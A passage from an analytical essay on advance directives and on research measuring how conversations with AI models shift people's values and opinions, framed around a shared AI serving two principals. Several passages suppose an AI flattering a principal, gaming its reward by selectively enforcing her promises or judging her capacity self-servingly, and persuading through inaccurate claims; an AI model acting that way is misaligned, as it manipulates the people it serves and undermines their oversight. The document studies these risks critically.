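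*Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* (2022), a German study, identifies two features that ordinary psychiatric directives lack. A self-binding directive lets people consent in advance to involuntary admission or treatment, and they can't revoke it in the circumstances they wrote it for.

The Netherlands is one of very few countries with explicit rules for these documents. Anyone aged 16 or over can make one with the clinician responsible for her care. An independent expert, usually a doctor, must first confirm that she has capacity, which here means that she can reasonably assess her own interests in the matter. The directive describes the circumstances that call for compulsory care, the treatments she accepts, how long they may last and the conditions for stopping them. It is valid for a limited period.

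A relapse alone does not bring the directive into force. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (Nauta and Meynen, 2025) describes the usual procedure under the act that took effect in 2020. A public prosecutor applies to a civil judge with a statement from an independent psychiatrist, who must not have treated the patient in the past year. The judge must find that the patient has a mental disorder, that it creates a risk of serious harm, and that no voluntary or less intrusive care would be enough. In very urgent cases, the mayor can authorise temporary care. Carers must respect the wishes of a patient who has capacity, unless her life is in danger or she poses a serious risk to others.

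To change or withdraw a directive, the patient follows the same steps as when she made it. Slabbers explains in *De Wet verplichte geestelijke gezondheidszorg*, a lawyer's guide to the act, that she must have capacity at that moment. A patient who changes her mind between episodes can therefore end the arrangement. Dutch law lets her make decisions while healthy that bind her when she is ill, but not when she is healthy again.

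Some advocates want to go further. According to *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (2020), such contracts are usually meant to hold even when the patient is most likely legally competent, such as when someone with a drug addiction wants to give in to a craving. This version is the most controversial, but it is also much closer to what Ada would need if she wanted the AI to hold her to her first wishes.

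Dutch citizens can refuse treatment in an advance directive, but according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (2025), a psychiatric patient's refusal no longer holds once she meets the criteria for compulsory care. Her directive is therefore more dependable when it asks for what her doctors would want to do anyway than when it refuses care. Ada should worry that an AI might be biased in the same way, holding her firmly to the promises that raise its reward and finding exceptions to the rest.

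The Dutch rules on self-binding directives date from 2008, but *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, an interview study by Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), reports that completion rates are very low and that clinicians rarely provide compulsory care on the basis of a directive. Delay is one obstacle. Another 2023 paper with the same main title, which compares three European countries, notes that authorisation can take over four weeks, and a manic episode can do a great deal of damage in that time.

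The Dutch government has drafted a reform that would create a shorter procedure for people with a self-binding directive, including temporary compulsory care before the judge has ruled. It would also limit formal capacity tests to a few occasions, such as the making of a directive, the first use of a compulsory treatment and a dispute about capacity. This is partly because capacity fluctuates and a test captures only a moment, according to the explanatory memorandum, the *Memorie van toelichting*. The reform is not yet law. *Wetgeving in te dienen bij de Tweede Kamer*, a list of health bills planned from the second quarter of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027, omits it, though it may only be delayed. The Mental Health Act 2025 takes a softer approach in England and Wales by promoting "advance choice documents", which inform clinicians of a patient's wishes but do not commit her to treatment.

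### Why most people with bipolar disorder approve

Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, surveyed people who might use such a directive. In late 2017 the charity Bipolar UK sent a questionnaire to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. One question was whether a care plan should hold even if the person who wrote it no longer agreed with it during an episode. Of the 932 people with a self-reported diagnosis who completed the survey, 77% thought this was a good idea, 13% were neutral and 10% were against it.

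The researchers then analysed the reasons that 565 of them gave. Among the 463 supporters, 89% mentioned distorted thinking during illness, and many described a definite switch from one state to another. Only six of the neutral or opposed respondents gave the reason that critics of these directives often raise, which is that doctors will enforce them too early, while the patient can still decide for herself.

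About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as a plan going out of date. Two fifths thought their views during illness could be valid, and the same share objected that the directives threatened their autonomy or rights. One respondent enjoyed being manic and got a lot done, but expected a psychiatrist to push for advance agreement to treatment anyway. Another had a controlling family and found a permanent commitment daunting.

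The survey may overstate support. Fewer than 6% of the people on the mailing list completed it, even counting carers, and the question began by mentioning that some people like the idea. Most of those who gave reasons were white British women, and most were well educated. But a third of them had been detained under mental health law, and the figure was higher among supporters (36%) than opponents (25%), so the support doesn't seem to come from people who have never faced compulsion.

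Their main reason doesn't apply to Ada. People with bipolar disorder can call their thinking during an episode distorted because they have recovered and looked back on it, often several times. If Ada turns to clinics, she may never turn back, and then nobody can call the change an episode. One opponent remarked that a person might change their mind while well and forget to update the plan, which fits Ada's case better.

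### Margo's contentment and her earlier wishes

People with dementia usually don't recover and look back either. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman called Margo who had developed Alzheimer's disease in her fifties. She painted the same picture repeatedly and enjoyed mystery novels she couldn't follow, and he thought her one of the happiest people he had known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagines that she had signed a document while healthy, refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she ever had Alzheimer's. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

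Dworkin thinks doctors should respect Margo's advance directive. He distinguishes experiential interests, which concern how life feels, from critical interests, which concern whether a life goes well by the person's own convictions. Margo still has experiential interests in her painting and her books. But only the earlier Margo could judge her life as a whole, and she judged that living her last years with dementia would spoil it. That judgement still stands because she has never replaced it. For Dworkin, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives by their own values, and the present Margo can no longer do that.

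The lawyer Rebecca Dresser replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that most people who sign such documents know very little about what dementia will be like for them. She also doubted that people care as much as Dworkin supposes about giving their lives a coherent story. A competent cancer patient who planned to refuse treatment can reconsider if the illness turns out to be more bearable than she expected, but Margo can't revise her document to reflect a contentment she didn't foresee. Dresser would therefore have doctors protect the patient as she is now.

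In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that Dworkin sets too high a standard. Many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, even without a grasp of their whole lives. They consider some desires worth having and would think it a mistake to lose them. One patient took pride in contributing to a researcher's study, although he could never have organised it himself. Jaworska thinks carers should respect values like his and help him act on them. Margo may have lost even the ability to value, so the argument applies best to people at earlier stages.

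Even if Dworkin is right about Margo, his argument gives Ada no reason to freeze her values. His defence of the document depends on Margo being unable to form new convictions about her life, and Ada has formed some. She also easily meets Jaworska's lower standard. Dresser's point about ignorance counts against treating Ada's first instructions as especially authoritative, since she gave them before she had spent a day working with the AI. But in these cases a disease changed the patient, so none of the three had to consider what to do if an interested party had caused the change, or to apply anything like the tests of whether a new value is a person's own.

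### Requests and conduct that no longer match

Dutch euthanasia law allows something like Margo's document. Since 2002, a doctor has been able to act on a written request from a patient who can no longer express her will, if she made the request while competent and at least 16. In 2016 a doctor ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's. She had written that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in a home for people with dementia, but a later version of her request referred to the moment when she herself thought the time was right. In conversation she sometimes said she wanted to die, but not yet. The doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. She still moved during the procedure, and her family held her down.

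A court in The Hague acquitted the doctor in 2019, and the Dutch Supreme Court let the acquittal stand in April 2020. The Supreme Court held that a doctor may follow a written request that the patient can no longer confirm. The request must cover the patient's current situation, but if a passage is unclear, the doctor can use other evidence of what the patient meant. The doctor must also watch for behaviour or remarks that suggest the situation is not the one the patient foresaw. Finally, the patient must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement, so even a perfectly worded request would not allow a doctor to end the life of someone as happy as Margo.

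English law gives more weight to a person's conduct. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, an adult can refuse specified treatments in advance. The refusal is no longer valid if she withdraws it while she has capacity, or if she has done anything else "clearly inconsistent with the advance decision remaining his fixed decision". It also doesn't apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances she didn't anticipate would have affected her choice. The Act requires capacity for a withdrawal but doesn't mention it for inconsistent conduct, so one could argue that Margo's enjoyment of her life should count against her earlier refusal.

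A High Court case from 2003, before the Act, involved a real change of values. A young woman had signed a refusal of blood transfusions as a Jehovah's Witness. She later became engaged to a Muslim man, agreed to return to Islam, the religion she had grown up in, and stopped going to Witness meetings. She never withdrew the document. When she fell critically ill and couldn't speak for herself, her father told the court what had happened. The judge held that the refusal was no longer valid, because it had been based entirely on a faith she had given up.

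This case is closer to Ada's situation than anything in psychiatry. The young woman's engagement had plainly influenced her, but the decision depended on whether she still held her old faith, not on how she came to leave it. The judge also held that courts should resolve doubts in favour of preserving life, which makes sense because a patient who survives can refuse treatment next time. The nearest equivalent for a budget is to prefer an option the principals can still undo, such as keeping a piece of forest for another year while they find out what Ada wants.

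### What a shared AI could borrow

The table sets the legal instruments side by side.

| | Dutch self-binding directive | English advance decision | Dutch written euthanasia request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | Consents to compulsory psychiatric care | Refuses specified treatments | Asks a doctor to end her life |
| When it takes effect | In the circumstances it describes, with a risk of serious harm | When she lacks capacity for the decision | When she can't express her will and suffers unbearably |
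| Who decides | A judge, after an independent psychiatrist's report | Her clinicians, or a court if there is a dispute | A doctor, after consulting an independent one, with a committee's review afterwards |
| What can end or defeat it | Expiry, or withdrawal while she has capacity | Withdrawal while she has capacity, or clearly inconsistent conduct | Withdrawal, or signs that her situation is not the one she foresaw |

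These instruments are for people who can't decide for themselves, and Ada can. English law presumes that an adult has capacity unless someone shows that she can't understand, retain or weigh the relevant information, or can't communicate a decision. An unwise choice is not enough to show incapacity. Ada would pass this test as easily after three years of flattery as before. A clause that held her to her first wishes if she lost capacity would protect forests from a manic episode or dementia, but not from a change of values. To cover that, the clause would have to bind her while she still had capacity, which goes well beyond what Dutch or English law allows.

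If a finding of incapacity let the AI disregard a principal, Ben would have a reason to seek one whenever Ada became inconvenient. This is a reason against stretching the idea of incapacity to cover bad influence.

The shared AI is a poor judge of Ada's capacity, just as it is a poor judge of whether her new values are her own. The Dutch psychiatrist must not have treated the patient recently, and the AI would fail any equivalent rule. If its reward rises when she turns to clinics, it would also gain by certifying her as competent then and by doubting her competence if she turned back. A second copy of the same model would hardly be independent, so the principals would do better to choose a person they both trust.

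Narrow scope and expiry are easier to copy. Ada's instruction to ignore her could cover a single decision, such as selling the forest reserve, and lapse after two years unless she renewed it. The time limit would also reduce Parfit's worry about long promises, since people usually change little in two years.

The Dutch rule on withdrawal is also useful because it requires people to be as deliberate in undoing a directive as in making one. Ada and Ben could agree that any request to move more than ten units a year takes effect only after three months and a conversation with someone independent. If Ada's new concern for clinics is genuine, clinics would lose about 6 of the 25 units they would have received that year, whereas under frozen weights they would lose 25 every year. The delay would keep whims and panic from changing the weights, but it would probably not stop an influence that had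 worked on her for years.

A promise is harder to revise when other people have relied on it. A patient makes a self-binding directive mainly for her own good, so she can usually revoke it while she is well without wronging anybody. Suppose Ben spends 40 units on a clinic building because Ada has promised to pay its nurses from her half of the budget in the fourth year. By then, she would rather fund schools. She has capacity, and the new view is entirely her own, so the law on directives would let her change her mind. But Ben would be left with a clinic building and no nurses, and contract law would normally require Ada to get his consent or compensate him, even if her change of heart is sincere.

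Under the English trust law rule from *Saunders v Vautier* (1841), beneficiaries who are together entitled to all the property can end a trust early, even against the wishes of the person who set it up, if they are all adults with capacity and all agree. By analogy, Ada and Ben could jointly release the AI from any promise, including a promise to ignore them, but Ada alone couldn't release it from a promise Ben had relied on.

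Parfit doesn't mention whether the peasants knew about the Russian's document. If they had known and built barns on the land because of it, his wife would have had a reason to refuse him that didn't depend on whether he was still the man she married.

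## Controlled experiments: how far AI use shifts values and for how long

A three-month delay before large changes helps against whims set off by a conversation with the AI only if those whims fade within three months. Researchers can test how quickly such effects fade by randomly assigning who talks to an AI and about which topic, then asking everyone the same questions again later. But these experiments measure several different things, some of which have little to do with how Ada and Ben should divide their budget.

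The simplest outcome is a factual belief. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, 955 people each discussed a conspiracy theory or another unfounded belief with a language model that argued against it. Their confidence in the belief fell whether they were told the model was an AI or a human expert. Like the news of the blight, a corrected belief is not a reason to change Ada's terms.

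Attitudes to a policy are harder to classify. Someone who turns against a new dam may have learned new facts or changed her values, and we can't tell which from a single rating of how much she supports it. Measures of general values, such as how much she cares about achievement compared with helping others, are much closer to the values a principal brings to the agreement. Other experiments measure preferences about AI itself, such as whether people would rather confide in a chatbot than in a friend. Changes in these preferences wouldn't justify moving any money between forests and clinics, but they do affect how much influence the AI will have next year.

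### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether an AI can shift people's priorities without trying to. They paid 200 American adults to read a stranger's dilemma, write at least 30 words of advice, and then answer a questionnaire about their own values. Everyone did this three times in one session, with a different dilemma each time. In one dilemma, a person had been offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner liked the city where they lived.

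In the second round only, 150 participants first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each model was instructed to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend anything, and the instructions named no values. The other 50 participants read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

The questionnaire asks people to rate, from 1 to 6, how much they resemble the person described in each short portrait. Rahman and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating from her individual ratings, so that the scores show which values she puts above others. They then compared personal focus, which combines self-enhancement and openness to change, with social focus, which combines concern for others with tradition and security.

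All the groups started slightly on the social side. After the chat, ChatGPT users had moved 0.43 points further towards personal focus than the readers had, Claude users 0.38 and Gemini users 0.31. These shifts are 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, within the range psychologists get when they deliberately target particular values. Most of the movement was in self-enhancement, and people didn't report caring much less about others.

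After one more task, which took about six minutes, the differences between the chat groups and the readers had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08, and none was statistically significant. About a third of this narrowing came from the readers, who also drifted towards personal focus, so the chat groups hadn't fully returned to where they began.

It isn't clear why the shift happened. Rahman and colleagues suspect the cause is that commercial models share the individualistic outlook of rich Western countries. But the live models could also raise points that the fixed text left out, and the chat took a few minutes longer than the reading. What people thought of the models didn't predict how far their values shifted, so Ada couldn't protect herself by watching for an AI she especially liked or trusted.

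A shared AI that asked Ada about her priorities just after discussing a grant with her might therefore record a passing shift as her settled view. Rahman and colleagues suggest asking before the conversation, separately from it, or again later. Their measure would probably have missed the change that matters to Ben, because the theory behind the questionnaire counts both caring about nature and caring about other people as self-transcendence, and the researchers didn't analyse the two separately.

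### A month of daily conversations

The longest of these experiments lasted 28 days. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) worked with OpenAI and analysed 981 people who used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics, or topics of their own choice. On the first and last days, participants said whom they would choose for venting or talking about personal issues. They could select one or more of four options: a chatbot, a human online, a human in person, and no preference.

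| Assigned topics | Chose AI, day 1 | Chose AI, day 28 | Change for AI, in points | Change for humans, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | +11.6 | −10.3 |
| Free choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | +9.5 | −5.4 |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | −1.2 | −1.5 |

After adjusting for initial answers, and compared with the impersonal group, the odds of choosing AI at the end were about 3 times as high in the personal group and 2.25 times as high in the free-choice group. Only the personal group had a significantly larger fall in choosing a human than the impersonal group. So daily use alone didn't produce the shift, and the topic of conversation mattered.

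A gap on the first day weakens this comparison. The personal group was already 11 points more favourable to AI than the impersonal group, a difference that chance would rarely produce in groups of this size. Fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people who enrolled were in the analysis, mostly because the others missed tasks or surveys, so the groups may also have lost different kinds of people. Adjusting for initial answers corrects only part of the imbalance between the groups. Nobody asked participants again after the month ended, so the experiment can't show whether the new preference outlasted the daily conversations.

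Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, in which people described an emotional experience for five minutes to a chatbot or another participant, assigned at random regardless of their preference. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to a chatbot said they would choose one over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that using AI for support makes people more likely to choose it again. But according to their counts, about 68% of the chatbot group had preferred AI beforehand, so that group barely changed. In the other group, the share preferring AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%, so most of the gap seems to come from people who found talking to a stranger better, or at least less judgmental, than they had expected.

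If Ada must talk to an independent person before her terms change, that conversation may shift her values too. Liking to confide in chatbots doesn't entitle her to different terms, but if it leads her to take more personal questions to the AI and fewer to her friends, the AI has more chances to influence her and she hears fewer objections.

### Persuasion after two weeks, a month and five weeks

None of these chatbots was instructed to change anyone's values, but many other experiments give the model that instruction and follow up with participants later. In an early example, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) reported lasting reductions in conspiracy beliefs after conversations with GPT-4. Later work addressed moral and political questions.

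In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts, for five minutes each, with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below. For the other four acts, participants chatted about something harmless, such as cats and dogs.

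Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, ratings that started high fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the chat and to 6.81 at the follow-up. Ratings that started low, which only 26 people had, rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Ratings of the other acts didn't change significantly. Participants found both kinds of chatbot about equally likable and convincing. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants didn't notice the attempt to persuade them.

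The immediate shifts are fairly convincing, but the two-week results are less so. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer again. Control ratings that started above 5 also fell between the session and the follow-up. The paper describes the effects as growing over the two weeks, but the changes after the first day weren't statistically significant. The shifts also didn't reliably carry over to how much punishment people thought the wrongdoer deserved, so a change in what Ada calls wrong might not change what she wants the AI to do about it.

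The political experiments are much larger. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues paid 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). On average, the persuasive chats lasted nine minutes and moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. In the part of the study with a one-month follow-up, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

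*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested models that argued for candidates in national elections. In the United States, a pro-Harris model made people 3 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than a pro-Trump model did. The corresponding effects in Canada and Poland were 6 to 10 points. About a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study. Nature Asia (2025) points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effects may differ in ordinary life.

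Much of this influence worked through factual claims. When Lin and colleagues told the pro-Poilievre model in Canada to avoid facts and evidence, its effect on voting intentions fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. Hackenburg and colleagues found that asking a model to provide information worked better than asking it to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values. In their most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of these were inaccurate. Many of the resulting shifts are probably at least partly changes of belief. If Ada turned to clinics after a conversation like that, someone should check the claims with her before anyone considers new terms.

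*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) compared chatbots with a video of a human advocate, both arguing about immigration policy, in an experiment with 5,198 people. Among the 3,412 who answered again five weeks later, both methods still had an effect, and the researchers couldn't tell the two effects apart. This direct comparison doesn't support Teng and colleagues' suggestion that AI may have a more lasting influence than people do, which they base on conformity to other people's opinions typically fading within about three days.

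### What a waiting period would filter out

Value priorities slipped back within minutes in one experiment, while more than a third of a political shift remained after a month in another. The political shift probably lasted longer because political chats supply arguments that people can remember. Rahman and colleagues think their chats temporarily made some values more prominent, as recently used ideas tend to be, without changing how much people cared about them in general. Values can also shift for longer when someone targets them. Rahman and colleagues cite a 30-minute exercise in caring about others whose effects psychologists could still detect four weeks later.

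Waiting even one night would probably remove shifts that disappear by the next task. Slower effects are harder to plan for. Suppose a conversation makes Ada want to move 10 units from forests to clinics, and a month later she wants to move only 4, roughly as in the political experiments. If the shift keeps shrinking at that rate, 10 × 0.4³ = 0.64 units will be left after three months. But perhaps 6 of the units were a passing effect and the other 4 a settled change, so 4 will remain however long she waits. Researchers who ask people only just after the chat and a month later can't tell which of these is happening.

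The effect of the waiting period depends on what Ada does during it as well as on its length. Suppose she has a similar conversation every month, each one adds 10 units to the shift in her values, and 40% of the accumulated shift remains by the next. The accumulated shift approaches 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 16.7 units, just after each conversation and 6.7 units just before the next. No experiment has established that the effects add up in this way, but if they do, waiting achieves little while the conversations continue. The AI should therefore stop discussing forests and clinics with her during the waiting period and keep paying out under the old terms.

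Ada could then use a form that the AI has no part in to say how she would divide the money, once when she asks for the change and again after the break. The AI would make only the smaller of the two shifts she asked for. If she first asks to move 25 units to clinics and a month later wants to move 10, the AI would move 10. If her change of mind is genuine and complete, clinics lose only about 2 units because of the month's delay.

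The wait would also filter out some good changes, because people forget sound arguments as well as bad ones, so Ada should be able to reread the reasons that moved her. The wait would miss slow-acting influence too. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports tentative evidence, from a small sample, that writing arguments against one's own political side with an AI's help has a delayed but more durable effect on how well people see the other side's perspective. If such delays are common, Ada's second answer could reflect more of the AI's influence than her first.

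A more serious problem is that the wait would change the AI's incentives. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to predict which replies would change people's minds most, then used it to choose among replies. This made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. They trained the predictor on immediate changes, but a developer could train one on answers from a month later. If a shared AI's reward depended on what Ada still wanted after the break, ordinary training might also push it towards the kinds of persuasion that last. A change in her values may therefore last through the wait and still fail every test of being her own.

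### When people learn what moved them

Evidence is mixed on whether telling Ada about the influence would be enough. In two experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues had people write about social issues with an assistant whose autocomplete suggestions favoured one side. According to beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (2026), the attitudes of the 2,582 participants moved towards the AI's position. Neither a warning beforehand nor a debriefing afterwards made a difference, according to The Transmitter, and most participants described the suggestions as reasonable and balanced.

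Warnings seem to work better against a chatbot that argues openly. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a general warning helped when given before a conversation of at least three exchanges. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT became less persuasive when the researchers told people it was politically biased, even though it was arguing for the consensus among economists and had been instructed not to fabricate evidence. So a warning can also make people resist good arguments, and Ben might want to issue one whenever the AI started to praise forests.

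A person who keeps an attitude after a debriefing may be content to hold it even after hearing how she came to it, or she may not believe the suggestions affected her. Few researchers distinguish these cases by asking whether she wants to keep the view now that she knows. Rahman and colleagues told participants the purpose of their study only after the last questionnaire.

Nearly all these experiments also measure survey answers, which people usually give for a small payment and with nothing at stake. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on behaviour as well. Its measures included attitudes to a petition and the organisation behind it, but it warns that results for attitudes may be a poor guide to what people do. Ada's spending might therefore be better evidence than her answers. If she tells the AI that she now cares as much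 about clinics as forests, but still gives all her private donations to forests, Ben could reasonably ask her to wait another month.

The experiments may overstate how much a stranger could shift her values, since people outside a paid study can close the chat. But a shared AI may have more influence than the experiments suggest, because it would have years instead of minutes and she would have her own reasons to keep talking to it. A closer test would have pairs of people divide real money through a shared AI for several months, then show half of them how its conversations had influenced them. Everyone would divide the money again after a month without the AI.

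## Repeated surveys and usage records: attributing a shift to AI

Some participants in such a test would divide the money differently the second time even if no AI had spoken to them. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how much moral answers change on their own in *Moral Change or Noise?*. They asked people which of two invented patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, such as number of dependent children, years of life they stood to gain and number of violent crimes committed. Each session had 60 of these choices, and six of them came up twice in every session. Sessions were at most three days apart, and the analysis covers the 404 people who passed the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions.

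On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. Their answers were most consistent when nearly everything favoured one patient. Answers varied more when the choice was close by the person's own standards, when they considered more of the patients' features, and when they took longer to decide, so carelessness probably doesn't fully explain the variation.

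A survey given once before and once after will show even more movement. If someone departs from her usual answer at random one time in five, her two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%, even though she hasn't changed her mind.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate how much that person cared about each feature. Models from sessions further apart agreed slightly less. The researchers split the participants at the median on each measure, and 153 of the 404 fell in the less stable half on both. A median split labels about half of any group less stable, however steady everyone is, so this isn't the share of people who changed their minds.

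AI models trained on people's choices were worse at predicting the choices of those 153 people than of the 147 who were in the stabler half both times. The error rate was 16 points higher for one type of model trained on a single person's choices, and 5 points higher for a language model trained on everyone's. For the least stable group, predictions mostly got worse as the training data got older.

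Many of the steadier participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, which may mean that they were tired or that they had worked out what mattered to them. An AI should probably ignore a change caused by tiredness and follow one that came from working out what matters, but the choices look the same in both cases, so Keswani and colleagues want researchers to collect people's reasons as well. Their study lasted two weeks at most and used laypeople and imaginary patients. Over several years, Ada's answers would vary at least this much, and any real change in values would add to that variation.

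### A week of conversations with Claude

Usage records cover far more people than a survey can, and they show people dealing with their own problems. *Who's in Charge?* analyses 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025, looking for signs that an AI could distort someone's beliefs, value judgements or actions. In one of its examples, which fits Ada's case, a woman is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. If an AI convinces her that the forest is only scrubland, it distorts her beliefs. If she knows what the forest is worth, but the AI pressures her into putting economic needs first without her noticing, it distorts her value judgement.

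A transcript rarely shows what someone really values, so the researchers mainly counted conversations in which a distortion could happen. A small Claude model filtered out irrelevant chats, and a larger one rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe. For value judgements, the rating depends on how much the user defers to the AI on moral questions. It is none if the AI helps users clarify their own values, moderate if they regularly let it decide what is right or wrong, and severe if they systematically trust it over themselves. Anthropic estimates the rates at about 1 in 70 conversations for mild, 1 in 210 for moderate and 1 in 2,100 for severe. In the moderate and severe cases, users nearly always asked for the AI's verdict and rarely pushed back.

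The larger model's ratings were within one step of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient standard, since a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one step of everything except "severe". The rates are good enough to show that heavy moral deference is uncommon, but too rough for fine comparisons.

The classifier would also miss some of the influence that Ada and Ben should worry about. Its instructions exclude conversations in which the AI only validates value judgements that the user already holds. The AI that flattered Ada whenever she mentioned clinics might therefore be rated "none" in every conversation. Only someone who read months of these conversations together would see the pattern.

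### Regret as a test of influence

The researchers also looked for users whose value judgements the AI had actually distorted. A transcript counted only if it showed the user adopting a moral view from the AI and later saying that she regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. A user who tells the AI that it talked her into a view that isn't really hers would count. A user who says she has been questioning her values lately would not, nor would one who credits her therapist with showing her that she was wrong.

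The researchers found no cases under this rule in the week's conversations. They found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations, using a similar rule that also required regret. The rule for beliefs required only that the user said the conversation had given her a false belief or made her surer of one, or that she had acted on it, and 0.048% of conversations met it. A separate sample of conversations that users had rated apparently did contain some distorted value judgements, because *Who's in Charge?* reports that users rated the conversations with such judgements worse than average.

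The rule has the sensible purpose of not treating ordinary moral learning as harm. But it misses anyone who expresses regret only in a later conversation or to a friend, because the researchers examined each conversation in isolation. It also misses anyone who regrets her new view without realising it came from the AI.

Above all, a count based on regret misses people whom the AI changed and who never regretted it. The flattered Ada is glad to care about clinics, so the count would leave her out. Most users who adopted false beliefs kept them instead of expressing regret. Participants in Teng and colleagues' study didn't seem to notice that a chatbot was trying to change their moral ratings. The more completely an AI changes someone's values, the less likely that person is to disown the new ones, so the count is least reliable where the AI's influence was most successful.

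The rule can also be wrong in the other direction. Someone who regrets a view may blame the AI for it even though she would have come to hold it anyway. Her regret is good evidence that she doesn't want the view, but much weaker evidence of where it came from.

The researchers also looked for a trend in a sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations. Between late 2024 and late 2025, the share with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions rose, most sharply around June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in what people talked about can't fully explain the increase. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about that time, but the increase took several months, and the mix of people who rated their conversations may have changed.

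Better models alone could produce such a trend. Suppose 1,000 rated conversations include 20 worrying ones and 500 complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the total falls to 600, and the same 20 worrying conversations rise from 2% to 3.3% of it. Anthropic considers this explanation among others and can't distinguish between them.

### Twelve changes of mind

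To find out whether an AI changes people's values, researchers need to know how often those values change without it. Suppose 100 people use an AI for a year and 100 similar people don't. In the first group 12 people change a certain value, and in the second 4 do. The AI seems to have produced a net increase of 8 changes, but it may have caused more than 8, because it may also have prevented some that would otherwise have happened.

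Each person is one of four types, depending on what she would do with and without the AI. The results fit a range of ways to divide 100 people among these types, and the table shows the two extremes.

| Type of person | If the AI prevents no changes | If it prevents as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with or without the AI | 4 | 0 |
| Changes only with the AI | 8 | 12 |
| Changes only without the AI | 0 | 4 |
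| Never changes | 88 | 84 |

In both columns, 12 people change with the AI and 4 change without it. So the AI accounts for at least 8 of the 12 changes and possibly all of them. The chance that a randomly chosen person among the 12 would not have changed without the AI is therefore between 67% (8/12) and 100%. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derive the general formulas for such ranges and show that they are as narrow as the data allow.

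The lower figure is exact if the AI never prevents a change. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) calls this assumption "no-prevention". The earlier estimate that three quarters of Ada's possible changes would be induced also relied on it. The assumption is doubtful for an assistant that learns from a person's past behaviour and steers her back towards it, because that assistant would prevent changes as well as cause them.

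The calculation also assumes that the two groups are alike apart from the AI, which random assignment makes likely. If people who were already reconsidering their values are more likely to take up AI, they will change more often whatever it tells them. The calculation further assumes that nobody in one group influences anyone in the other, and that 12% and 4% are the true rates. With 100 people in each group, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 15 percentage points. With 1,000 in each, it runs from about 6 to 10.

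If the people without the AI make the same shift two years later, the AI only brought the change forward for those who used it. That would still matter to Ben, because the money would have moved two years early.

Ordinary instability in people's answers makes the range much wider. Suppose the AI adds 8 changes, and 20 people in each group also give a different answer the second time for no lasting reason. If nobody else changes, the survey records 28 changes with the AI and 20 without it. The chance that any one of the 28 would not have happened without the AI could then be as low as 8/28, or 29%. Researchers who don't know how much answers normally move can't tell these two situations apart, and if they have no comparison group, they may attribute all 28 changes to the AI.

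No test can identify which 8 of the 12 people changed because of the AI. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid, 2014) describes the same problem in a court case. Ann took a drug and died, and the court wants to know whether the drug killed her. A clinical trial can establish how often the drug kills people, but nobody can observe what would have happened to Ann if she hadn't taken it.

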